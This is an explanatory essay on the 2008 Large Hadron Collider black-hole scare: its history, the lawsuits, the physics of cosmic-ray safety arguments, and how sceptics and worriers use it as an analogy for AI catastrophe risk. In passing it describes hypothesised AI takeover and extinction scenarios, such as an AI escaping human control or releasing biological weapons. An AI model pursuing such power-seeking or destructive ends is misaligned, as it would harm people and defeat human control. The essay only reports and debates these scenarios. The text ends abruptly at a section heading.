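# The Large Hadron Collider black-hole scare as an argument against fear of AI

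## What was the scare over black holes at the Large Hadron Collider?

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a particle accelerator at CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics near Geneva. In the years before it started in September 2008, a few critics warned that it might make a black hole that would swallow the Earth. CERN's physicists answered that there was no danger. Newspapers around the world covered the dispute, and opponents in the United States and Europe went to court to stop the machine but failed. Protons have collided in the LHC since November 2009, and no such disaster has occurred. Some people who doubt that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe now cite the episode as a false alarm and compare today's warnings about AI to it.

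### The machine and the feared objects

The LHC occupies a circular tunnel 27 kilometres long, about 100 metres under the border between France and Switzerland. Magnets steer two beams of protons around the ring in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light. The beams cross inside large detectors, which record the debris from proton collisions. CERN designed the LHC for collision energies of 14 teraelectronvolts (TeV), or 14 trillion electronvolts, seven times what its nearest rival, the Tevatron near Chicago, could reach. For shorter periods, the LHC collides lead nuclei, which are much heavier than protons.

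Physicists mainly hoped to find the Higgs boson, a particle that theorists had tied to the origin of mass but nobody had yet observed. They also hoped for clues to dark matter, to conditions just after the Big Bang, and to whether space has more dimensions than the three we see. *The Black Hole Case* (Eric Johnson, 2009), a law professor's long history of the dispute, notes that some also hoped to detect the traces of a tiny black hole as it evaporated. Critics worried that such a black hole might not evaporate.

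A black hole is a region where gravity is so strong that not even light can escape. A microscopic black hole would be far smaller than an atom, and under some theories with extra dimensions, the LHC could make one. Critics feared that it would stay inside the Earth and grow until it consumed the planet. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks, and critics feared that it would convert any ordinary matter it touched into more strange matter, until the Earth was a dense, inert ball about a hundred metres across. Vacuum decay is the idea that empty space may not be in its most stable state, so a violent enough collision could tip it into another state and destroy the universe as we know it.

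People worried that the LHC's proton collisions could create black holes. The fear that collisions between heavy nuclei could create strangelets arose earlier, over an older collider in New York.

### The alarm of 1999

In the summer of 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, was preparing to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). Walter Wagner, a reader of *Scientific American*, wrote to the magazine to ask whether RHIC might make black holes. The editors printed his letter in the July issue with a reply from Frank Wilczek, a physicist then at Princeton who later won a Nobel Prize. Wilczek thought black holes at RHIC were not credible, but added, apparently as an afterthought, that there was a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" of making strangelets. Although he called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", *The Sunday Times* in London ran a story about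 the danger on 18 July, and American papers followed.

By the end of the month, Brookhaven's director had asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a review. In their report of 28 September 1999, they considered a strangelet disaster "firmly excluded" on theoretical grounds. They also gave an argument from observation, the cosmic-ray argument, that nature has long produced collisions at least as energetic as the collider's and the Moon has survived them. Three theorists at CERN separately reached the same conclusion and wrote that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Frank Close, a physicist at Oxford, compared the chance of making a strangelet with that of winning the top lottery prize three weeks in a row, and said the trouble was that people believe they can win it three weeks in a row.

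Wagner sued in San Francisco and New York to stop RHIC from running at full energy. The suits failed, and the press lost interest. According to Johnson, a Cambridge physicist later found that serious mathematical errors in both safety papers had made the risk look smaller than it should have. Hardly any reporters returned to the subject.

### CERN's reviews of 2003 and 2008

The Brookhaven panel had dealt with black holes briefly, writing that a collider powerful enough to be even remotely dangerous in that way was "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. Its rough calculation made the usual assumption that space has three dimensions. In 2001 Steven Giddings of the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Scott Thomas calculated that if there were extra, hidden dimensions, the LHC might make a black hole every second. Savas Dimopoulos of Stanford and Greg Landsberg of Brown published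 a similar prediction at about the same time.

CERN could no longer rely on the 1999 answer. Its director-general asked a panel of six scientists, one of them from CERN, for a new study, which appeared in 2003. The panel accepted that under the new theories the LHC would produce black holes. It saw no "conceivable risk" in this, because the black holes would evaporate almost at once, by a process that Stephen Hawking had predicted in 1974 but nobody had observed.

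A year later William Unruh, whose own work had helped to establish Hawking's prediction, wrote with Ralf Schützhold that whether real black holes radiate "remains an open question". Wagner was quick to cite the paper. Unruh told *The New York Times* that the critics had missed his point, and that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate. But the 2003 safety case had relied on evaporation. In 2007 the machine was nearly finished and reporters and the public were sending inquiries, and CERN set up a second panel, the LHC Safety Assessment Group. According to Johnson, all five members were physicists from CERN's own theory division. In June 2008 the panel concluded that black holes from the LHC would present "no conceivable danger", this time relying mainly on the survival of astronomical bodies that cosmic rays strike. CERN's Scientific Policy Committee and the executive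 committee of the American Physical Society's particle-physics division endorsed the review.

The remaining critics made their own calculations. Otto Rössler, a biochemist and chaos theorist at the University of Tübingen, calculated that the earliest the world could end was slightly more than five years after the first full-energy collisions. Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist, made a milder case in August 2008, arguing that CERN's analysis left a residual risk. He wanted the laboratory to raise the collider's energy in steps.

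### The lawsuits

On 21 March 2008 Wagner and Luis Sancho, acting without a lawyer, filed suit in federal court in Hawaii against CERN, the US Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and Fermilab, the laboratory that ran the Tevatron. Scientific American, in *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider*, identified Wagner as a retired radiation safety officer and Sancho as a Spanish science writer. They alleged that the LHC might destroy the Earth by creating a strangelet, a microscopic black hole or a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with a single magnetic pole. They feared that a monopole would set off a runaway reaction.

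An American court has no obvious power over a machine in Europe. Wagner and Sancho tried to get around this with the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires US agencies to study the environmental effects of any "major Federal action" before taking it. They argued that because US agencies had helped pay for the LHC, those agencies owed the public an environmental impact statement. The connection was tenuous, and as Johnson points out, even a win would only have paused the project while officials wrote the statement.

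Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii heard *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* on 2 September 2008 and dismissed it on 26 September. The United States had contributed $531 million to the LHC's construction, less than a tenth of the $5.84 billion that U.S. officials gave as the total, and it was a non-voting observer on CERN's council. Gillmor held that this limited funding and control did not make the LHC a major federal action, so her court had no jurisdiction. She did not assess the physics, though she had a brief from three physicists, including Wilczek, and a government declaration that the collisions were safe. She wrote that the suit reflected "disagreement among scientists" and that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but she thought it belonged in politics.

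Wagner appealed, and on 24 August 2010 three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on a different ground in *Luis Sancho v. US Department of Energy* (2010). They found that Wagner lacked standing, the right to bring the case. He needed to show a real injury or a credible threat of one, a link between that injury and the US government's actions, and a likelihood that a ruling in his favour would help. He showed none of these. He had alleged only "potential adverse consequences", and the judges held that "speculative fear of future harm" is not an injury. The US government did not control CERN. CERN was not a party to the case because nobody had properly served it with the complaint, so a court order would have changed nothing at CERN.

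In the first of those findings, the judges were describing what Wagner had alleged. They did not examine whether a black hole could form or grow.

In Europe, a suit against CERN in the Swiss courts failed because CERN has immunity there by treaty. Rössler's group complained to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg that the LHC's risk analysis had not followed standard regulations. The group told Swissinfo, in *Scientists throw spanner into Big Bang machine*, that it wanted to prompt a debate about such experiments. The court refused to halt the start-up. According to Johnson, it did so in a brief e-mail on 29 August 2008, without giving reasons. Swissinfo reported in *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* that the court had yet to rule on a further claim that the experiment violated the right to life.

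German courts examined the warning more fully than courts elsewhere. A German citizen living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, asked them to make her government use its CERN membership to limit the LHC to energies that older accelerators had already reached. She feared that in the worst case the planet had less than five years left. She lost in Cologne in September 2008 and on appeal that winter. She then took her case to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), which refused to take it up on 18 February 2010.

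The German judges wrote that the greater the possible harm to life, the lower the probability at which the state must act, and that science must be able to exclude an apocalyptic outcome for practical purposes. But they also required a complainant to first give a coherent account of how the danger would arise, however large the feared disaster. She could not simply demand that the government disprove the warning. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, anyone could stop any research project by inventing a warning to fit it. They found that the complainant in this case had relied partly on ideas that nobody had published or worked out even in outline.

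Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that courts cannot decide a scientific controversy themselves. It said that weighing the competing views is the government's job, and that a court's role is to check whether the government has done this responsibly. The judges noted that most scientists who had studied the question saw no danger in the collider, and that even the minority claimed only that nobody had refuted their scenarios.

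One later German ruling sounds more like a finding on the science. Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* quoted the justice ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia as calling a hazard from the LHC "impossible" according to the state of science, but the ministry based this on CERN's own reports of 2003 and 2008. The dismissals add little to the evidence that the LHC is safe, because most of them would have come out the same way had the danger been real.

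### Public alarm and the start of the machine

By the late summer of 2008 the story had spread beyond the physicists and the plaintiffs. *The Times*, *The Guardian*, *Time* and many other papers and magazines reported the doomsday fears, usually with a scientist's dismissal of them. The German parliament's research service prepared a paper on the question, *Das LHC-Projekt am CERN* (Lübbert 2008). In its subtitle, Daniel Lübbert asked whether black holes posed a danger, and he revised the text five days before the collider started. In Bucharest, Romania's Conservative Party protested on 9 September to demand that CERN stop.

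People telephoned and e-mailed LHC scientists to demand that they halt the experiment, and some threatened to kill the scientists. Hackers also broke into the LHC's computers, according to Ashley Tan on a law review's blog. In India, a sixteen-year-old girl reportedly killed herself on 10 September, distressed by predictions of doomsday on a television news channel.

The mood inside CERN was impatient. In August the physicist John Ellis, a member of the 2008 safety panel, gave a talk to help his colleagues answer the critics. He cited a poll in which most people thought the LHC was not worth the risk, and he called its critics "nuts". He said the best answer was to get the LHC working, and within weeks everyone would know that the panel had been right. Johnson objects that Ellis must have known a few weeks would not prove this, since a stable black hole could sit in the Earth unnoticed for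 a long time before it did any harm.

CERN sent the first protons around the ring on 10 September 2008, the day many people had feared. No protons collided that day, so the collider could not have made a black hole. Nine days later a faulty electrical connection caused an arc that punctured the vessel holding the liquid helium that cools the magnets. The escaping helium tore part of the machine from its anchors in the concrete floor, and repairs took 14 months.

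The LHC's first collisions came in November 2009, with beams of up to 1.2 TeV each. On 30 March 2010, protons collided at 3.5 TeV per beam while physicists crowded the control room of the ATLAS detector to watch (Physik Journal, 2010). CERN raised the energy to 4 TeV per beam in 2012, the year it announced the discovery of the Higgs boson, and to 6.5 TeV in 2015. The LHC restarted in April 2022 after another shutdown and later reached 6.8 TeV per beam, or 13.6 TeV in total, just short of the energy its designers had planned.

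Johnson wrote his history partly for judges who might one day face another doomsday case, and he listed "artificially intelligent machines" among the technologies that could lead to one. In this comparison, an AI catastrophe means that AI causes human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human control. A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to such a catastrophe, and it means little unless they say which outcome it covers and by when.

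## Who compares fear of AI with the collider scare, and what do they argue?

Few well-known sceptics about AI catastrophe seem to mention the LHC. More often they list predicted disasters that never happened. They write more about nuclear war, overpopulation and the "Y2K" computer bug than about colliders, which are at most one item on these lists. Some writers who do compare AI with a collider argue nearly the opposite, that physicists worried about far smaller risks than the ones AI researchers now report.

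### Pinker's list of doomsdays

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, came close to the comparison in a 2018 newspaper essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*. He complained that the list of existential menaces had "ballooned", and cited as an example *Our Final Hour*, a 2003 book in which the astrophysicist Martin Rees described about a dozen ways humans might bring on their own end. Pinker picked out the two collider fears, black holes and strangelets. His own list also includes nanobots, teenagers who brew a deadly virus in their bedrooms, and an AI that turns people into raw materials.

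Pinker does not mention the LHC, although by 2018 it had been colliding protons, on and off, for eight years. He compares fear of AI to a different false alarm, Y2K. Early programmers saved memory by storing only the last two digits of a year, so many old programs would treat 2000 as 1900. Computer scientists warned of trouble, and the predictions grew to include plane crashes and nuclear meltdowns. The world spent about $100 billion on repairs. Almost nothing went wrong on 1 January 2000, and according to Pinker the many countries and small businesses that had made no repairs had no problems either. He grants that not every warning is a false alarm, but he takes Y2K as a reminder that people, including technologists, are prone to "techno-apocalyptic delusions".

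His arguments about AI itself concern what such a machine would be like, and their strength does not depend on what happened to computers in 2000. He says the fear that an AI would seize power confuses intelligence with a drive to dominate. Humans evolved to have both, but he argues that engineers could build an intelligent machine without that drive. He also thinks the fear that an AI would destroy us while pursuing a badly chosen goal rests on two absurd assumptions. One is that engineers clever enough to build an all-powerful machine would be foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. The other is that a machine brilliant enough to rewire brains would be too stupid to understand what people meant.

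Y2K is also an awkward choice, because people disagree about whether it was a false alarm. George Pitcher, an Anglican priest, is about as sceptical of AI doom as Pinker in *AI alarmism is all too human* (Pitcher, 2026). But he once worked on the Y2K bug in Britain's Cabinet Office, and he says that no aircraft crashed "because we were on top of it". Pinker compares people who say this to a salesman of elephant repellent. The LHC would have suited Pinker's argument better, because CERN answered the fear of black holes with safety reviews and made no repairs that could be credited with preventing one.

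The dispute resumed in September 2026, when Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Alexander puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three, without giving a date. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined to debate but stood by his claim that "most of the doomer scenarios are preposterous". Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, responded partly by listing Pinker's own failed predictions. By Alexander's account, Pinker doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that language models would get much better. The models at issue in 2022 could not reliably add one trophy to two. By October 2026, an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Wrong forecasts can therefore also count against people who offer reassurance.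 But Alexander's list is about how capable AI will become, and someone who was wrong about that could still be right that capable machines will not kill us.

### Other lists of failed prophecies

*Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026) has the year's fullest list of past alarms, but the list does not include the collider. It begins after the First World War, when a British prime minister warned that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. John Mueller, a political scientist, then cites the ambassador Joseph Grew, who thought a war with the Soviet Union "as certain as anything in this world", and the scholar Hans Morgenthau, who wrote in 1979 that the world was moving towards a nuclear war that nothing could prevent. After the Cold War, Mueller says, the alarmists turned to Japan, China and terrorism, and as those threats subsided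 they were left with AI.

But Mueller's list mixes false alarms with dangers that restraint may have averted. He agrees with a *New York Times* editorial that "human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to", and he describes how the great powers gave up the Cold War. If restraint prevented a nuclear war, Morgenthau was wrong to call the war inevitable, but the danger was real and his warning was not a false alarm. Many people who warn about AI are asking for the kind of restraint that Mueller thinks worked.

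Mueller has a better point about how people phrase their warnings. Morgenthau did not hedge his, but someone who gives AI a 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity in the next decade can say ten years later, if all is well, that they were "90 percent right". One outcome cannot test a forecast like that, just as one dry day cannot show that a 10 per cent chance of rain was too high. Some AI warnings are easier to check. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) challenges *AI 2027*, a scenario of April 2025 that Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI releases biological weapons and kills almost everyone in mid-2030.

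Shorter versions of the list are common. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming before the fear that AI "will disassemble humanity for parts". The Irish Times' *AI apocalypse?* (2026) says, "Dire predictions have accompanied every so-called dangerous advance". Other sceptics draw a parallel with the Covid pandemic instead. Pitcher mentions earlier technology panics but thinks that fear of AI has more in common with the conspiracy theories about Covid vaccines. Michael Lind's *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (2026) also compares it with the pandemic, but his case is mostly about regulation. He thinks that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with AI, because AI is a tool with different uses in different industries and there is no "one" AI to regulate.

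One essay, Project Syndicate's *Apocalypse Not Now*, treats the LHC the way Mueller treats nuclear war, but it doesn't mention AI. Writing from Princeton a year after the supposed Mayan apocalypse of 2012, its author, a physicist, placed the LHC's black holes and RHIC's strangelets at "roughly the same level of absurdity" as Y2K and the Mayan calendar. He complained that doomsayers go quiet when a prophecy fails and come back with the next one, and he wanted them to forfeit at least a bottle of champagne.

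### Four arguments in one comparison

These writers all move quickly from the past alarms to AI. That step could rest on any of at least four arguments, each of which requires different facts to be true.

The false-alarm argument is the most common. Mueller relies on it, and the lists in *Palladium* and *The Irish Times* suggest it.

Premise 1: People have often warned that a new technology would destroy humanity or civilisation.

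Premise 2: Those warnings, including the one about the LHC, were false alarms.

Premise 3: The warning about AI is a warning of the same kind.

Conclusion: The warning about AI is probably a false alarm too.

The argument depends most on premise 3, which gets the least attention. Whoever draws up the list is choosing a reference class, the past cases to compare with the new one, and a different choice could give a different answer. The LHC helps support premise 2 because it is a cleaner example than nuclear war or Y2K. But it is only one example, and how far it should lower anyone's estimate of the risk from AI is a separate question. Pinker's concession about Y2K suggests that he would not accept the argument without qualification.

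The argument from expertise concerns whom to believe.

Premise 1: Most physicists who studied the LHC said that it was safe, and they were right.

Premise 2: Most experts on AI likewise say that it will not cause a catastrophe.

Premise 3: On technical dangers, such experts are more reliable than the people who dispute their view.

Conclusion: We should believe the experts who dismiss the fear of AI.

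The LHC scare suits this argument far better than Y2K does, because computer scientists gave the Y2K warning. The physicist writing in Project Syndicate comes close to making the argument when he describes the "scientific illiteracy" of the strangers who write to him and the "meaningless mathematics" of the people who feared black holes. But he also insists that data, principles and mathematics, not credentials, settle scientific questions.

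Premise 2 is the weak one. An article in the Winter 2025 edition of New Humanist collects some estimates of the risk from AI. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, thought an AI catastrophe was less likely than an asteroid strike, with a chance well below 1 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years at 10 per cent if governments do not regulate it strongly. The median estimate in a 2023 survey of AI experts was a 5 per cent chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment within 100 years if someone builds a superintelligence. That is far from what physicists said about the LHC. A sceptic can still reply, as Ball does in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, that building a technology does not make someone an authority on its dangers. But a sceptic who says this gives up premise 2 and asks the public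 to distrust many of the experts.

The third argument is about the people who are afraid.

Premise 1: People are drawn to stories in which technology destroys the world, whether or not the danger is real.

Premise 2: The fear of AI is such a story.

Premise 3: If a fear would have spread anyway, the fact that it has spread is poor evidence of danger.

Conclusion: We should give little weight to how many people fear AI, or how strongly.

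Pinker supports premise 1 by citing Prometheus, Faust, Frankenstein's monster, more than 250 films about the end of the world, and polls in which about one person in seven worldwide, and at least a quarter of Americans, expected the world to end in their lifetime. He also thinks that commentators benefit from gloom, because the public sees those who predict disaster as serious and calmer ones as naive. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* traces the mood to films that followed the atomic bombings of 1945, such as *Dr. Strangelove* and *Godzilla*, and treats the fear of nuclear war as one source of the fear of AI. It names a second likely source, a loss of faith that democracies can manage change, after shocks such as 9/11 and the 2008 financial crisis.

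The LHC scare fits premise 1 well. Many people were most afraid of 10 September 2008, a day on which no protons collided. The Princeton physicist who wrote in Project Syndicate had experienced how such a fear reinforces itself. In 2008 Grigory Vilkovisky, a Russian physicist, announced a proof that a black hole stops radiating once it has lost about half its mass. The Princeton physicist wrote that if this was right, black holes from CERN might last long enough "to be taken seriously". He meant as a scientific phenomenon, but readers thought he meant as a threat to the Earth.

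But this argument has a modest conclusion, and people who use it tend to claim more. It gives a reason to ignore the level of alarm, but not to ignore a particular argument that AI is dangerous, just as the popularity of disaster films is no reason to ignore an astronomer who has found an asteroid. The article in New Humanist does not overclaim. It describes how a moral panic over AI might work, with experts who treat preventing extinction as a sacred duty and legislators who rush through laws that outlast the fear, but it does not conclude that the danger is unreal. It argues that any law against the danger should be open, proportionate and reversible.

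The last of the four, the tiny-chance argument, allows that the danger may be real.

Premise 1: Scientists could imagine the LHC destroying the Earth, and some would not call the chance exactly zero.

Premise 2: It was right to run the LHC anyway.

Premise 3: An AI catastrophe is likewise something that we can imagine but that has only a tiny chance of happening.

Conclusion: The chance of an AI catastrophe is no reason to stop building AI.

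Something like the first two premises must be true, or nobody could ever start anything new. The German judges made the same point when they refused to let an invented warning stop a research project. The problem is premise 3. Pinker writes of exotic scenarios with "minuscule or unknown probabilities", as if the two were much the same, but they are very different. He argues that an expert who gives a rare event a probability of 0.01 or 0.00001 is only reporting how confident they feel, because nobody can replay history and count how often the event happens. If he is right, neither the survey's 5 per cent nor "minuscule" is reliable. The LHC physicists had the cosmic-ray argument, so they did not have to rely on how confident they felt.

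### The collider as a reason for caution

The tiny-chance argument can also support concern about AI. If a very small chance of destroying the Earth was worth years of study at CERN, then a larger chance deserves more. The philosopher Derek Leben begins *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* with the LHC. He calls Rössler's objection "almost laughable", but says that most physicists called a disaster extremely unlikely and none called it utterly impossible. He then asks how large the probability of destroying humanity has to be before it outweighs the benefits of an activity, and turns to AI. His title refers to Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument that believing in God is prudent because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. Leben overstates his point about the physicists a little, because the phrase "no conceivable danger" in CERN's 2008 review comes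 very close to "impossible".

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, addressed Leben's question quantitatively in late 2023. *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* compares five cases, one of which involves a collider (RHIC, in 1999).

| Case | Feared disaster | Acceptable chance that someone proposed | What the scientists did |
|---|---|---|---|
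| First atomic bomb, 1942–45 | The bomb ignites the atmosphere | 3 in a million | Did the calculations, then tested the bomb |
| Recombinant DNA, 1973–75 | Altered bacteria escape and spread disease | None | Paused, then resumed under strict guidelines |
| RHIC, 1999 | Mainly strangelets | 2 in 100 million; a critic wanted 1 in a quadrillion per year | Wrote two safety reports, then ran the collider |
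| Messages to other stars, from about 2005 | Hostile aliens learn where we are | None | Argued for years without agreeing |
| AI, from 1951 | AI escapes human control and ends life on Earth | Perhaps 2 in 100 | Some called for a pause in 2023; development went on |

The figure for the atomic bomb comes from the novelist Pearl Buck. In 1959 she recalled Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, telling her that he would have stopped if the calculated chance of destroying the Earth had been above about three in a million. Compton lived another three years and never disputed her account. However, Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, said in 1976 that igniting the atmosphere was "simply impossible". AI Impacts multiplies Compton's limit by the 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, which gives about 7,000 expected deaths. Counting people not yet born raises the figure to at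 least 30 million.

The reviewers of RHIC never settled on an acceptable limit for the risk of disaster. Brookhaven's panel used the survival of the Moon to calculate an upper bound on that risk, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100 billion depending on the assumptions. The panel called this a comfortable margin in a first draft, but its final version declined to say what chance would be acceptable. The theorists at CERN called their own bound, 2 in 100 million, "safe and stringent". The physicist Adrian Kent objected a year later that even this bound meant 120 expected deaths over ten years. He argued that no government would allow an experiment that was certain to kill 120 members of the public by radiation. He derived a ceiling of one in a quadrillion per year from the usual limits on radiation hazards, and a ceiling ten million times lower if future generations count.

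The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he might accept a risk from AI of up to 2 per cent if humanity would then learn the answers to its greatest questions. With today's population, a 2 per cent risk of extinction means about 160 million expected deaths. In a survey that AI Impacts cites, the median AI researcher put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction higher, at between 5 and 10 per cent depending on the wording of the question. Even 5 per cent is more than 16,000 times the limit Compton set, even though he believed that stopping might hand the world to the Nazis.

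The gap is so wide that it would remain even if the numbers were considerably wrong, but the estimates were made in different ways. Physicists calculated upper bounds for RHIC from the age of the Moon and the rate of exploding stars, and they thought the true chance was far lower. The 5 per cent for AI is a typical opinion from a survey. AI Impacts says that AI researchers have no agreed method for calculating the risk and no strong theory to base a calculation on. Someone who thinks the opinions are worthless will think the same of the comparison. But anyone who accepts the survey's estimate cannot cite RHIC or the LHC as a precedent for going ahead, because nobody at Brookhaven or CERN proposed to run a collider with a 5 per cent chance of destroying the Earth.

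The older cases give the sceptic some support, since none ended in disaster, but only the bomb and the collider look like plain false alarms. Nobody knows whether the messages to other stars were safe. Biologists working with recombinant DNA took precautions first and relaxed them as the experiments turned out mostly safe. Paul Berg, who led the committee that asked for the pause, said in 2007 that they had overestimated the risks, but he still thought "the prudent approach" had been sensible because they had no data at the time. Biologists in the 1970s had no theory that could settle the matter, and AI researchers are closer to their position than to that of the physicists at CERN.

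Some people also cite the collider to complain about a lack of consent. They object less to the size of the risk than to a few specialists taking it on behalf of everyone else. AI Impacts found that scientists have generally preferred to keep such discussions among themselves, and that Brookhaven seems to have published its review only because of newspaper coverage. Kent wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to join the debate, and everyone to agree on the acceptable risk well in advance. The science-fiction writer David Brin complained that enthusiasts for sending messages to other stars were willing to "bet all of human posterity" on their assumptions.

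The complaint against CERN is about who had the right to decide how small a risk is small enough. In CERN's defence, its physicists published their reasoning, outsiders checked it, and a referendum would not have improved the calculation. This shows that the physicists had good grounds for their answer, but it doesn't settle who had the right to decide. Even the physicist in Project Syndicate, who scorned the black-hole scare, thought ordinary courts unfit to judge such disputes, because they get stuck on jurisdiction and the evidence is too technical for the judges. He suggested an international tribunal, modelled on the courts at The Hague, that would appoint an impartial panel to hear each case.

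## How did physicists rule out a dangerous black hole?

CERN gave several arguments against a dangerous black hole. Under the standard theory of gravity, the LHC could not make a black hole at all. If space has extra dimensions, it might make one, but quantum theory implies that the black hole would vanish almost at once. If quantum theory were wrong about that, cosmic rays would have been making the same lasting black holes for billions of years in stars that astronomers can still see. The argument from stars took by far the most work, because the more obvious argument that the Earth has survived cosmic rays does not cover every kind of black hole.

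### Why a black hole was conceivable at all

A black hole forms when enough energy is in a small enough space for gravity to overwhelm every other force. Gravity between single particles is normally far too weak for this. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), the report of CERN's second safety panel, compares the energy of one LHC collision to that of two colliding mosquitoes. In the standard theory, gravity between particles becomes strong at the Planck energy, about 10^16 TeV, which is nearly 10^15 times the LHC's 14 TeV.

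In the late 1990s theorists proposed that space has extra dimensions, too small for us to notice. Gravity would spread into all of them, while matter and the other forces would stay in the familiar three. Over distances larger than the extra dimensions, gravity would obey the usual inverse-square law. Over smaller distances it would strengthen much faster as two particles approach each other. If spacetime has D dimensions, including time, the force between two masses at short range grows as 1/r^(D−2), where r is the distance between them. Halving the distance makes gravity 4 times as strong in the familiar case of D = 4, and 32 times as strong if D = 7. Gravity could therefore become strong at about 1 TeV, within the LHC's reach, and still appear weak in every earlier experiment at larger distances.

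The size of the extra dimensions matters a great deal for safety because it determines how far the strong gravity extends. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, calculate their radius for a Planck energy of 1 TeV. With two extra dimensions (D = 6) the radius is about half a millimetre, with three about 4 nanometres, and with four about a hundredth of a nanometre, less than the width of an atom. A single extra dimension would be so large that people would have noticed it, unless it is warped, meaning that space curves sharply along it.

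This is why Giddings and Thomas, and separately Dimopoulos and Landsberg, predicted black holes at the LHC in 2001. If the Planck energy is near 1 TeV, two quarks that collide with several times that energy and pass close enough together will form a black hole thousands of times smaller than a proton. *Astrophysical Production of Microscopic Black Holes in a Low Planck-scale World* concludes that a Planck energy near 1 TeV is compatible with astronomical observations. But the idea remained speculative, and according to Giddings and Mangano, most physicists in the field found it fascinating and somewhat unlikely.

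### Why it should vanish at once

In quantum theory, pairs of particles and antiparticles constantly appear near the edge of a black hole. Hawking predicted that sometimes one of a pair falls in and the other escapes, carrying energy away, so the black hole loses mass. A smaller black hole is hotter and loses its mass sooner. Giddings and Mangano estimate that one the LHC could make would last about 10^-27 seconds, in which light travels less than a thousandth of the width of a proton. The black hole would decay into ordinary particles before it could meet another nucleus.

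A simpler argument also implies that these black holes would decay, without relying on Hawking's calculation. In quantum mechanics, a heavy object breaks up into lighter ones unless a conservation law forbids it. The electron, for example, is stable because electric charge is conserved and no lighter particle could carry its charge away. If two quarks can combine into a black hole, the black hole has no conserved property that the quarks lacked, so no conservation law prevents it from decaying into ordinary particles. Ellis and colleagues add that the rate of decay should be directly related to the rate of production, so black holes that are easily produced should also decay quickly.

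Hawking's derivation uses waves of such high frequency that known physics may not apply to them. Later theorists derived his result without those waves, and some found the same effect in models of fluids with regions that sound cannot escape, much as light cannot escape a black hole. William Unruh, whose doubts Wagner had cited, called Hawking's derivation "nonsense" in the abstract of a 2007 talk but the effect itself "almost certainly right". Still, nobody had yet observed the effect. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) reports that the theoretical papers on collider black holes did not treat them as a hazard, mainly because the papers all assumed evaporation. CERN needed an argument that would hold even if black holes did not evaporate.

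### The cosmic-ray argument

Cosmic rays are protons and heavier nuclei that arrive from space at high speed. Some of them hit the atmosphere harder than protons hit each other in the LHC, though the comparison takes a little arithmetic. In the LHC two protons of 7 TeV each meet head-on, and all 14 TeV can go into new particles. A cosmic-ray proton strikes a proton that is standing still, and most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. To produce an equally violent collision it needs an energy of

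E = s / (2mc²)

where s is the square of the collision energy and mc² is the rest energy of a proton, 0.000938 TeV. For the LHC, s is 14 × 14 = 196 TeV², which gives

E = 196 / (2 × 0.000938) ≈ 104,000 TeV

or about 10^17 electronvolts (eV). Physicists have observed cosmic rays of around 10^20 eV, a thousand times as much.

According to the figures in Ellis and colleagues, a cosmic ray above 10^17 eV strikes any given square centimetre of the Earth about once every 600,000 years. The Earth has 5 × 10^18 square centimetres of surface, so about 250,000 of these rays arrive every second, and more than 3 × 10^22 have arrived in the planet's 4.5 billion years. The LHC's two largest detectors each expected about 10^17 collisions over their planned lifetime. The panel concluded that cosmic rays had already carried out the equivalent of about a hundred thousand LHC programmes on the Earth. The Sun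 has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area and has undergone the equivalent of about a billion. The total for all the stars in the visible universe is about 10^31 LHC programmes, and it grows by about 30 trillion every second.

These totals are based on the assumption that the cosmic rays are protons. An iron nucleus shares its energy among 56 protons and neutrons, so it needs 56 times as much energy as a single proton for each of them to hit as hard, and rays of that energy are rarer. Giddings and Mangano estimate the Earth's total at about 10^22 collisions if all the rays are protons and about 2 × 10^20 if all are iron. Even the lower estimate is around a thousand times the number of collisions the LHC would produce.

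This count is enough to rule out some of the feared disasters. If such collisions could start a bubble of new vacuum anywhere, it would have spread at nearly the speed of light and consumed large parts of the visible universe billions of years ago. Magnetic monopoles interact so strongly with matter that the Earth would have stopped any that cosmic rays made. Black holes are harder to rule out because some of those made by cosmic rays might have escaped the Earth.

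### Why the Earth's survival is not enough

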